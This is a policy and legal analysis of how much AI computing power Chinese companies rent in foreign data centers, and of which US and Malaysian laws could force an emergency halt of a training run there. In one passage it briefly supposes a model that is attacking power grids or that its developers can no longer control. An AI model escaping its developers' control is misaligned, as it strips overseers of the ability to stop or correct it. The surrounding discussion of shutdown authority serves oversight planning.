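In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's median estimate is that Chinese companies have remote access to 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes, then used a computer to draw repeatedly from those ranges and add up the results. The largest source of uncertainty is the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. The range for INF Tech's project is narrow because its chip count is known. For data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, Zakaria used tender documents and other reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

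That multiplier is unavoidably a guess. Zakaria has heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for computing power but does not know how many neoclouds agreed, and considers them the least understood part of the market. The count and King's lower figure roughly agree, but both start from reported deals, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate evidence.

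In a companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimates that China's AI services and training need a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino suggests that such an estimate could help show how much computing power the country rents. Zakaria counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, including smuggled chips. The difference is about a million, which matches Zakaria's count of rentals.

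The match depends heavily on how Corvino accounts for idle chips. Corvino estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents installed, then divides by 20%, the assumed share of the whole Chinese fleet working at any moment. With 30%, the total falls to 1.9 million, which leaves almost none to be rented abroad, while with 10% it rises to 5.6 million, which leaves 3.8 million. The method also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Dividing only the roughly 270,000 chips busy at a given moment by 20% gives about 1.4 million, fewer than Zakaria finds inside China. Corvino's article therefore adds little to the case for a million rented H100-equivalents.

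The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, later estimated Chinese companies' remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article. The institute made that forecast before the United States announced the remote access rule, so 2.8 million is better read as what Chinese companies might have rented without the rule.

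| Estimate | Rented abroad, H100-equivalents | Share of all computing available to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| King, reported rentals | 670,000 | 27%, using Zakaria's count for China |
| ChinaTalk, low end | 600,000 | 25%, with 1.8 million in China |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| ChinaTalk, high end | 1.8 million | 50%, with 1.8 million in China |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | About 1 million of 4.6 million | About 22% |
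| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million of 8.8 million | 32% |

The institute's share for 2026 is lower than ChinaTalk's median mainly because it counts twice as much computing power inside China.

### Distance and Chinese data rules

Zakaria argues that Chinese companies probably can't use this capacity for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as signals travel between China and a foreign data center. A reader objected in the comments on ChinaTalk that latency shouldn't prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. Zakaria replied that latency was still an issue but agreed that the data rules were another big barrier.

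A signal takes 32.7 milliseconds to travel from Shantou, in southern China, to Singapore and back, according to the blogger kdwalmsley in *"Experts" wrong again*. That delay would badly slow a training run split between chips in the two countries, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it hardly matters when all the chips are in Johor and only the engineers are in China. Fetching the finished model is quick too. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour.

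Chinese companies seem to have trained models on computers abroad. The Financial Times' sources said parts of the training of Qwen and Doubao took place offshore, and Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects Chinese companies to lose mainly training capacity under the new American rules. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists cross-border latency, small allocations, queues and less freedom to customise the machines as difficulties of renting, but concludes that a developer able to rent enough systems might train its models without much trouble.

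Chinese law limits the transfer of personal data abroad, so a company may have to keep its Chinese users' conversations, and any training that draws on them, inside the country. Public web pages, computer code and text written by other models raise fewer such problems. Foreign chips are therefore well suited to the early part of training, which uses the most computing power, and to serving users outside China. A chatbot for people in Shanghai is easier to run in China, although those users would barely notice the 33-millisecond delay if it ran abroad.

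### Why nobody knows the total

The cloud companies are best placed to know how much foreign computing power Chinese companies use, but they don't publish the figures. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives the US government such figures either. Under the 2009 BIS letter, providers didn't have to ask their customers' nationality. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" rule that would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but in 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling for its implementation.

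When BIS announced the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, it did not say how much computing power restricted users were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). It may not have had a total of its own. Licence applications under the rule should give the agency better information, although operators that drop their Chinese customers will have no reason to apply.

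Satellite images show data centers' buildings and cooling equipment, but not their rental contracts. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of operating data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. Both percentages cover all data centers, including those with few AI chips.

Power reservations are a worse guide, because much of the computing power they could support may never be built. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to a minister quoted in Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). At the Johor campus's ratio of computing power to electricity, that would run 29 million H100-equivalents, more than chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that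 operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients.

### How much an emergency halt could reach

Foreign governments acting together could cut off half of the computing power available to Chinese companies if ChinaTalk's high estimate is right, or a little over a fifth if the Institute for Progress's estimate is right. Garcia Herrero places two thirds of China's overseas rental demand in Southeast Asia. Based on that share and the institute's estimate, stopping every Chinese rental there would affect about 15% of the computing power available to Chinese companies. A single country in the region could stop only the rentals within its borders.

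The effect on training could be much larger or much smaller than these percentages. Corvino estimates that about 128,000 H100-equivalents could handle all of China's training. That is probably too low for late 2026, since it is based on the reported cost of DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model, but the ByteDance and Oracle cluster is nearly five times that size. ByteDance could do most of its training there, or it could use the same machines to run TikTok for people in Europe and Brazil. An order to switch them off might therefore halt work on ByteDance's next model or mainly interrupt TikTok abroad. It would barely affect DeepSeek, which has kept its training in China.

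## The view that Washington could order a halt

The argument for American authority over rented clusters is that if Washington can decide who may use a chip, it can also forbid using the chip for a particular job. American export law still applies to an Nvidia chip after it leaves the United States, whoever owns it, and nearly all the advanced AI chips that Chinese companies rent abroad come from Nvidia.

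Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council, supporters in Congress and former officials such as Chris McGuire have argued that Washington should stop Chinese companies from training their best models on American chips. McGuire worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. An emergency halt would use the same authority as that restriction, but for a narrower and more urgent purpose.

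### How American law follows a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The regulations define a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a chip can be transferred without being moved.

Nvidia's chips fall under American law even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the version for advanced chips. If a Taiwanese factory builds a server around Nvidia chips and a Japanese dealer sells it to a Thai operator, American controls apply to each sale.

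The best legal basis for a halt is probably General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to sell, service or use an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. If a chip reached a Malaysian data center illegally, an operator who knows this and keeps using the chip commits a further violation. This probably explains why BIS had to assure bona fide data centers in May 2026 that they could go on using their chips until further notice. BIS could withdraw that assurance, and the operators would risk prosecution in the United States.

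American pressure has also shut down a foreign company's main operations without anyone ordering it to stop work. In April 2018, BIS cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American goods and technology after finding that it had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. About three weeks later, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. But ZTE needed a constant supply of American components to build its products, whereas a finished data center already has the parts it needs to run.

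Washington can impose such measures quickly. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used the 2018 act to issue the remote access rule without prior notice or public comment. The act also exempts most export control decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court.

The officials behind the rule argue that renting a chip can be as dangerous as owning one. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and warns that large amounts of computing power could help a Chinese company develop AI for weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. McGuire has mainly been concerned about purchases by the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters rule still applied, McGuire wrote that Chinese companies had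 been buying the chips "very likely at scale", according to The Blaze, a conservative news site. The site also reports that the buyers did not have to return the chips.

### What the remote access rule requires

BIS issued the rule but said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule came out during a scandal over Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang's ties to Megaspeed's former head.

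The main control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so knows they will go into a data center, in any country, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. It also covers the associated software and technology, and servers that contain the chips. Companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargo are treated the same way as Chinese ones.

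Under these regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. Suppliers and operators must therefore investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A supplier can often find out who the tenant is, because neoclouds usually need a guaranteed customer before they can pay for servers. A seller's honest mistake does not break section 744.24, but it could break the headquarters rule.

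The limit is 12 million TPP. For the H100, this works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B200, a server with eight B200 chips, gives a speed of 72 petaflops on 8-bit numbers. That speed assumes the chips can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros, a shortcut that BIS doesn't count. Without it, the server performs 36 petaflops, or 4,500 trillion operations a second per chip. Multiplying 4,500 by the 8 bits in each number gives the B200 a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips.

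The B300 is no faster on 8-bit numbers, but it performs about 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. BIS uses the number length that gives the highest TPP. For the B300, that is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, so about 220 of them reach the limit.

The known rentals are all far larger than this:

| Tenant and operator | Computing power | TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indosat | 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips | 92 million | 8 |
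| Tencent, a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| Alibaba, Megaspeed (one agreement) | 44,820 petaflops on 16-bit numbers | 717 million | 60 |
| ByteDance, Aolani (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| ByteDance, Oracle | 625,000 H100-equivalents | 9.9 billion | About 820 |

A Chinese company can still do useful work below the limit. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its December 2024 model, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The same training would take 760 H100s about five months. A patient developer could therefore train a model of that generation on rented chips under the rule, and an emergency halt that relied on licences would not stop the run.

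Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data to each other so that they function as one. If a Chinese tenant uses 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total of 900 puts the operator over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

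The rule can also apply to an operator long after it bought its chips. Suppose a Thai company lawfully buys 5,000 H100s for Thai customers, then decides two years later to rent them to a developer in Shanghai. The change of use counts as a transfer, so the company needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American seller.

BIS brought rentals under a law about the movement of goods by treating a change in a data center's use as a transfer, without having to declare that computing power itself is an export. Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule significantly narrows the position BIS took in its cloud letters but does not entirely overturn it.

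Foreign products normally fall outside the regulations if the American share of their value is small enough. In the new rule, BIS also removed this exception for sellers that know of a prohibited use, even if the chips make up only a small share of a large computer system's value.

#### Exempt systems and existing customers

Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system.

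It will also be hard to enforce. Many of the chips that rank videos can train a language model the next day, and the operator may not be able to tell that their use has changed. A halt based on export licences would be weakest against exempt clusters, since they have no licence for BIS to suspend.

Data centers that were already over the limit before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving their Chinese customers without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS is therefore threatening to restrict their future chip purchases and has not ordered them to disconnect anyone. A neocloud that needs no more chips could decide that its Chinese customer is worth more than its access to Nvidia.

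BIS might argue that such an operator is also making an unlicensed transfer. But if the same tenant keeps using the same machines for the same purpose, a change in end use or end user is hard to identify. That may be why BIS threatened restrictions on future exports. A new tenant after 19 November would give BIS a much clearer case.

BIS will judge licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal, so it could allow some rentals to continue under conditions. A government that wanted to be able to stop a training run might find a licensed rental more useful than a banned one, because it would know from the licence who the tenant was and could use the licence conditions to require the operator to cooperate.

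#### Licences for five countries

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for customers with no connection to China. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if whoever sends the chips reports the shipment, which Stan describes as a monthly requirement.

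The exemption does not apply to section 744.24. Oracle can send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a destination licence, but it still needs a licence if it knows those chips will give ByteDance more than 12 million TPP for uses other than recommendation. A Malaysian-owned operator needs a licence for its first chip, whoever its customers are. BIS can therefore question a Malaysian-owned operator about its tenants before it expands.

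BIS has also threatened governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, add licence requirements or lower their status under US export controls. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. These penalties would be costly for Malaysia, which sells a large amount of electronics to the United States. But Washington would have to decide on them and then wait for the other government to respond.

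### What the Entity List does to installed chips

On 23 November 2026, a week after announcing the rule, BIS moved to add seven companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand) in Thailand. Stanciuc identifies Swiftdata as Megaspeed's owner. Apex is the Alibaba subsidiary that rented computing power from Megaspeed, and Bloomberg reported that this may be the first time Washington has listed an Alibaba company.

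BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were involved, or would become involved, in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not claim to have proved that any of them had done so. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides whether to list a company. It can act on a risk without hearing from the company first, so a listing can in principle be very quick.

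The Commerce Department took a long time to blacklist Megaspeed. It began investigating the company in 2024, and its agents visited with Singaporean police in June 2025, 17 months before the listing. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted the company on the list for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained to CNBC that "commerce has the pen". Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had pressed for the listing, said Commerce still had to explain the delay to Congress.

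According to Tang, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. An AI emergency would be more urgent than a smuggling investigation. But the president would still have to weigh the risk to a trade truce with Beijing before issuing an order against Alibaba or ByteDance, and the evidence of danger would probably be less certain than officials would like.

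Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, even an ordinary server, and BIS presumes that it should refuse the application. Stanciuc notes that listed companies also have trouble getting spare parts and updates for equipment they already run. The listing does not require an operator to switch off its chips, and BIS does not control the operator's electricity supply or building lease.

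A cluster could run for years in this condition. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the chips or their memory. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 8% of its chips a year. An operator without replacements could take parts from idle servers and accept smaller training runs.

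In February 2015, BIS put the Guangzhou center that housed China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer on the Entity List, along with three other Chinese supercomputing organisations. The machine ran on Intel processors, and the listing blocked a planned upgrade to newer ones. Tianhe-2 still ranked first in the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers until June 2016. The listing slowed the machine's growth but did not stop the computing that most concerned American officials.

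A listing may have more effect on a neocloud, which depends on lenders, landlords and customers who can withdraw. Bridge Data Centres had already ended a contract with Megaspeed while the American investigation was under way. If other landlords do the same, some of Megaspeed's clusters may shut down because of the listing, though BIS cannot choose when.

The listing may change little about how Apex, as a tenant, uses machines that Megaspeed already runs. If access to computing power is a service and not an export, Apex receives no controlled item when its engineers log in. But the listing would make it much harder for Apex to take possession of the servers that Speedmatrix pledged to it, because BIS would by default refuse the necessary licence.

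Apex's listing does not cover its parent, Alibaba. In September 2025, BIS introduced a rule that automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Even in force, the rule would not cover Alibaba, because it extends restrictions only to a listed company's subsidiaries. Alibaba can still buy American goods for which it needs no licence, and its other subsidiaries can still sign rental contracts.

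### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress want to remove the doubt about whether export law covers remote use. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. The bill would extend US export controls to remote access, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. Lawler argues that controls on physical exports still let China "access our tech through the cloud", Tang reports.

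The bill would give BIS a firmer basis than section 744.24. Under the present rule, BIS has to connect a rental to the shipment or transfer of a chip, which is awkward when the chips are already in place and the tenant has not changed. Under the bill, BIS could require a licence for the tenant's use of the chips, even if nobody had moved or transferred anything. If BIS refused the licence, the operator would break the law each time it let the tenant log in.

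The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, include Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. In mid-November, Tang reported only that the House had passed the bill. It still needed a Senate vote and the president's signature, and it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

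The large House majority for the bill shows strong support for treating rentals like exports. The bill also weakens the claim that existing law plainly covers them, since Congress would have little reason to add a power that BIS already had. If the bill became law, it would create another licence requirement, but a foreign operator would still have to decide whether to obey it.

### Operators that Washington can order directly

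Washington has much more power over an operator headquartered in the United States. American courts can reach the company's managers, bank accounts and main assets, so disobedience could lead to fines or prison. A BIS letter in 2026 showed how quickly such a company may respond.

BIS sent the developer of a leading American AI model an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular activity. The letter restricted foreign access to the model, apparently because of worries that users could get around its safeguards. The model had gone on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. ChinaTalk says it took one day from the letter to the shutdown. The developer was probably Anthropic, since the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, reports that the administration restricted foreign access to that company's most advanced models in 2026.

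BIS had restricted only foreign access, but the whole service shut down, perhaps because the developer could not separate foreign users from American ones in time. The case is encouraging for the prospect of an emergency halt because one letter was enough, without a new law. But the operator of that public service knew exactly which model to switch off, whereas an American cloud company ordered to stop a Chinese tenant's dangerous training run might first have to find the run.

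The president also has emergency powers, the most relevant of which are in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The act allows the government to prohibit or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. ByteDance's contract with an American cloud company is such an interest, so the president could order the company to stop providing the service. A person who deliberately violates an order under the act can go to prison for up to 20 years.

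Presidents have already used IEEPA to claim authority over cloud services. In January 2021, an executive order let the Commerce Department bar American cloud companies from holding accounts for particular foreign customers, or set conditions on those accounts. It built on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015. Commerce proposed regulations in 2024 but did not finish them, so it has no tested procedure for imposing these restrictions. In an emergency, the president could issue a new order naming the customer directly.

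The president may not use the act to restrict the exchange of information or informational materials, such as films and publications. In 2020, the Commerce Department tried to bar American companies from hosting TikTok or providing it with other technical services. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the orders, in large part because of this limit.

ByteDance could make the same objection if an order shut down a chatbot or a video service. The government would have a better case against a training run, which publishes nothing while it is under way. ByteDance might reply that model weights are also information, and no court has settled that question. But the American cloud company would probably obey the order and leave ByteDance to sue, so even an unlawful order could cause a significant interruption.

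Other emergency laws are less suited to ordering a halt. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but cutting a data center's cables under that power might not stop a training run. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government work ahead of a company's other contracts, which could push a Chinese tenant off the machines it rents. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defense, so using it just to leave chips idle would invite a legal challenge.

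Washington's direct power over American companies could extend to most of the computing power in the known rentals. The cluster that ByteDance and Oracle share accounts for nearly four fifths of the computing power in rentals whose size has been published. If Oracle runs those machines, an order to its headquarters in Texas might stop more Chinese computing abroad than orders to all the known neoclouds together. The cluster's share is probably smaller when unreported rentals are included, and the four-fifths figure depends heavily on one estimate of the cluster's size.

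Chinese companies may have chosen data centers outside the United States partly to stay out of Washington's reach. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they prefer to rent in other countries because the US government has greater legal and practical ability to collect intelligence at home. Renting from an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia gives them only part of that protection. The servers are outside the United States, but staff at the cloud company's headquarters may be able to close the customer's account or switch off the servers remotely.

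The law is less certain if a foreign subsidiary runs the site. American sanctions usually bind companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches, but not their foreign subsidiaries, which are legally separate. The sanctions on Iran and Cuba do cover foreign subsidiaries, so the president could write an order that did the same. Washington could also order the American parent to use its control over the subsidiary.

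A foreign court can block that approach. In 1965, the US Treasury directed Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, to have its French subsidiary cancel an order for trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and a French court appointed an administrator who completed the order. That dispute involved several weeks of factory work, but if Oracle could stop a cluster from Texas within minutes, a court in the host state would be deciding after the shutdown whether to turn it back on.

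### Operators that Washington can only threaten

Megaspeed, Aolani and Indosat are foreign companies with machines outside the United States. A BIS official can tell them that continuing to run a job breaks American law, but can't send anyone into a Malaysian data center to shut the machines down. Whether the job stops then depends on how much the operator fears the consequences of continuing.

Some operators have good reason to comply with such an order. Aolani would have to buy nearly all the chips for its planned ByteDance cluster, so losing Nvidia's supply would end that plan. Nvidia releases faster chips almost every year, and a neocloud that cannot buy them will gradually lose its customers to one that can. The Treasury can threaten a worse penalty, which is to block a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. This usually cuts the company off from payments in dollars.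 A rational operator might give up one tenant for a week to avoid that.

Washington has less leverage over an operator it has already penalised. Megaspeed is on the Entity List, and BIS reviews all licence applications to supply it under a presumption of denial. Washington could offer to remove Megaspeed from the list or threaten its managers with prosecution, but it can no longer threaten to cut off the company's legal supply of Nvidia chips.

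General Prohibition Ten would strengthen the threat if BIS could show that an operator's chips had arrived illegally. The remote access rule's assertions about earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster call contestable, therefore matter in practice. If BIS treats such a deployment as a past violation, it can argue that an operator who knows of the violation must stop using the chips altogether. If the lawyers are right that earlier rentals were lawful, BIS loses that argument for every chip whose original sale was also lawful, probably including most of the rented ones.

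Washington's power also depends on data centers continuing to use American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Chinese companies to keep building data centers abroad and to put Chinese AI chips in them. BIS also claims authority over Huawei's Ascend chips, but losing access to Nvidia chips would not hurt an operator that buys only from Huawei, so BIS would need other penalties to make it obey.

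Licence conditions could turn the threat into a specific duty for operators that still want Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2026 that BIS had the authority to restrict foreign cloud services through conditions on chip exports but had not historically used it. BIS could require an operator in Malaysia to name a contact available at all hours, keep a list of each tenant's servers and cut off a tenant within an hour of an American request. An operator that refused would break a promise it had made to get the chips, but the person who would have to cut off the tenant would still be in Malaysia and subject to Malaysian law.

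## The view that the host government decides

If the operator and the tenant both refuse to stop a dangerous job in Johor, only the Malaysian state may lawfully force them to. Its police can enter the building, its courts can order staff to shut down the machines, and its officials can withdraw permits or have the electricity cut. American and Chinese officials can't enter the building without Malaysia's consent.

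International law makes the same distinction. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may often apply its law to events outside its territory, but may not use its power inside another state without permission. The case concerned a collision at sea between a French ship and a Turkish one.

A host government can have its police help with a foreign case, but it usually sets the conditions. Under Malaysia's Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act 2002, the attorney general generally has to refuse a foreign request if the conduct would not be a crime in Malaysia. Renting chips to ByteDance without an American licence is not a crime there.

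A host government's authority also covers cases that American export law handles badly. It doesn't depend on who made the chips, so it would apply to a data center full of Huawei processors. It applies to clusters that the remote access rule exempts because they are used to recommend videos, and to operators such as Megaspeed that have little more to lose from American penalties.

In 2021, police in Miri, Malaysia, seized 1,069 bitcoin-mining machines in raids and crushed them with a steamroller. Their legal ground was that the miners had stolen electricity. That ground would not apply to a data center that pays for its electricity, so the strength of this view depends on what other laws a host government could use.

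### Malaysia

Malaysia's government could lawfully stop a running data center, but Parliament did not have AI in mind when it wrote the main laws that allow this.

| Law | Ground for acting | Who would sign | What could happen to a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Public emergency or public safety | The king, or a minister he authorises | The government suspends the operator's licence or takes over its service |
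| Strategic Trade Act 2010 | An export offence, or help with weapons of mass destruction | The Strategic Trade Controller, a trade ministry official | Officers enter and seize the servers |
| Electricity Supply Act 1990 | Mainly meter tampering and unpaid bills | The utility, Tenaga Nasional | The site loses grid power |
| Local Government Act 1976 | None required | The local council | The operator loses its business licence |
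| Article 150 of the constitution | A grave threat to security, the economy or public order | The king, on the cabinet's advice | An emergency ordinance orders the halt directly |

The Communications and Multimedia Act is probably the best of these for an AI emergency, because the government doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. Since 2022, Malaysia's communications regulator has required cloud companies to hold a licence under the act. It is less clear whether a neocloud that rents a whole cluster to one foreign tenant provides a cloud service as the regulator defines it. A landlord that only leases out data halls probably doesn't provide one.

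An emergency ordinance could name the cluster and explicitly order the halt. Malaysia last proclaimed a nationwide emergency in January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the resulting ordinance let the government take temporary possession of buildings and equipment. The king can issue ordinances only when the two houses of Parliament are not both sitting. The cabinet would also have to agree that a training run threatened the country, which would be difficult to do within hours.

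#### The Strategic Trade Act and the permit rule of July 2025

Malaysia has applied its Strategic Trade Act, which controls goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, to AI chips. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the text that became the act, covers exports, brokering, and goods passing through Malaysia to other countries, but not the ordinary use of a machine that stays where it is.

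On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The Strategic Trade Controller imposed the requirement through a directive under section 12, a "catch-all" clause for goods not on the country's official list of strategic items.

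The directive may be narrower than the announcement. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), points out that section 12 applies only when an exporter knows or has reason to believe that the goods may be used in a weapons programme, in which case the exporter must notify the authorities 30 days in advance. On a plain reading, an exporter who has no such suspicion need not notify anyone, though the firm was unsure whether MITI would accept that. A company that deliberately breaks the section faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit.

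Malaysia's government could have settled the question by adding AI chips to its strategic items list, since every export of a listed item needs a permit. TechNode Global reported in July 2025 that the government was considering this. A year later, Malaysia still described the chips as "unlisted" when it notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the measure, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

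The rule applies to chips leaving the country. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) advertised an October 2025 workshop, organised with the US State Department, for freight forwarders and logistics companies, not data center operators. The act lets officials revoke a permit on national security grounds, and no court may review the minister's judgement of what national security requires. But an operator that imports chips and installs them has no export permit for officials to revoke. It doesn't need an import licence either, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

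Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has acknowledged the gap in the law. In November 2026, reporters asked him about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He replied that if the company bought the chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law" the government would use to investigate, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

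The act would be more useful if the danger involved weapons of mass destruction. Section 10 of the bill makes it a crime to give technical assistance intended for such a weapon, and section 28 lets authorised officers, including police, enter premises and seize goods connected with an offence. If someone in Johor were using a model to develop a biological weapon, officers might be able to seize the servers. They would have to argue that running the model counts as technical assistance, for which the bill gives examples such as training, instructions and consulting. Section 10 would not cover a model that was attacking power grids, or one that its developers could no longer control.

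A minister could also use the act to keep a finished model from leaving the country. The bill counts sending technology abroad electronically as an export, and it lets the minister add "any items" to the strategic list by publishing an order. If the minister listed the weights of certain models, a Chinese tenant would need a permit to download them from Johor. It is debatable whether weights count as "technology" under the act, and the order would not stop the training run that produces them.

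#### Investment approvals, electricity and water

Malaysia approves data centers through the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), an agency under MITI. By November 2026 it had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were operating. Approval gives MIDA influence over any company that wants to expand or keep its tax incentives, but there is little sign that it can order a running site to close. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that when Washington put Speedmatrix on the Entity List, MIDA prepared to advise operators not to host or serve the listed companies. The choice to advise operators suggests that MIDA lacked the power to order them.

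Malaysian judges have limited the electricity utility's disconnection power according to its purpose. In *Tenaga Nasional Bhd v Mayaria Sdn Bhd & Anor*, the utility replaced a tampered meter, then later demanded about a million ringgit within 24 hours and threatened to disconnect the customer. An appeal court ruled that it could not do so, because the power existed to deal with tampering, which had stopped three months earlier. The country's highest court considered the scope and limits of the power in *Tenaga Nasional Berhad v Chew Thai Kay & Anor* (2022). By the reasoning in the *Mayaria* case, Tenaga Nasional could not use an anti-tampering law to stop a training run at an honest customer's site.

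A minister might get around this with *Laws of Malaysia Act 128*, which provides for regulations under which the utility reduces or cuts off supply. The regulations don't have to wait for Parliament, which can annul them only if both houses vote to do so. This would be faster than passing a new law, but a judge might still ask whether the act was meant for an AI emergency.

Different authorities control other utilities. Malaysia's states, for example, have a large say over water, which many data centers need for cooling. Alhadjri (2026), in *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, reports Johari's complaint that such projects are sometimes approved without regard to the available supply. A state government could therefore help or hinder a shutdown.

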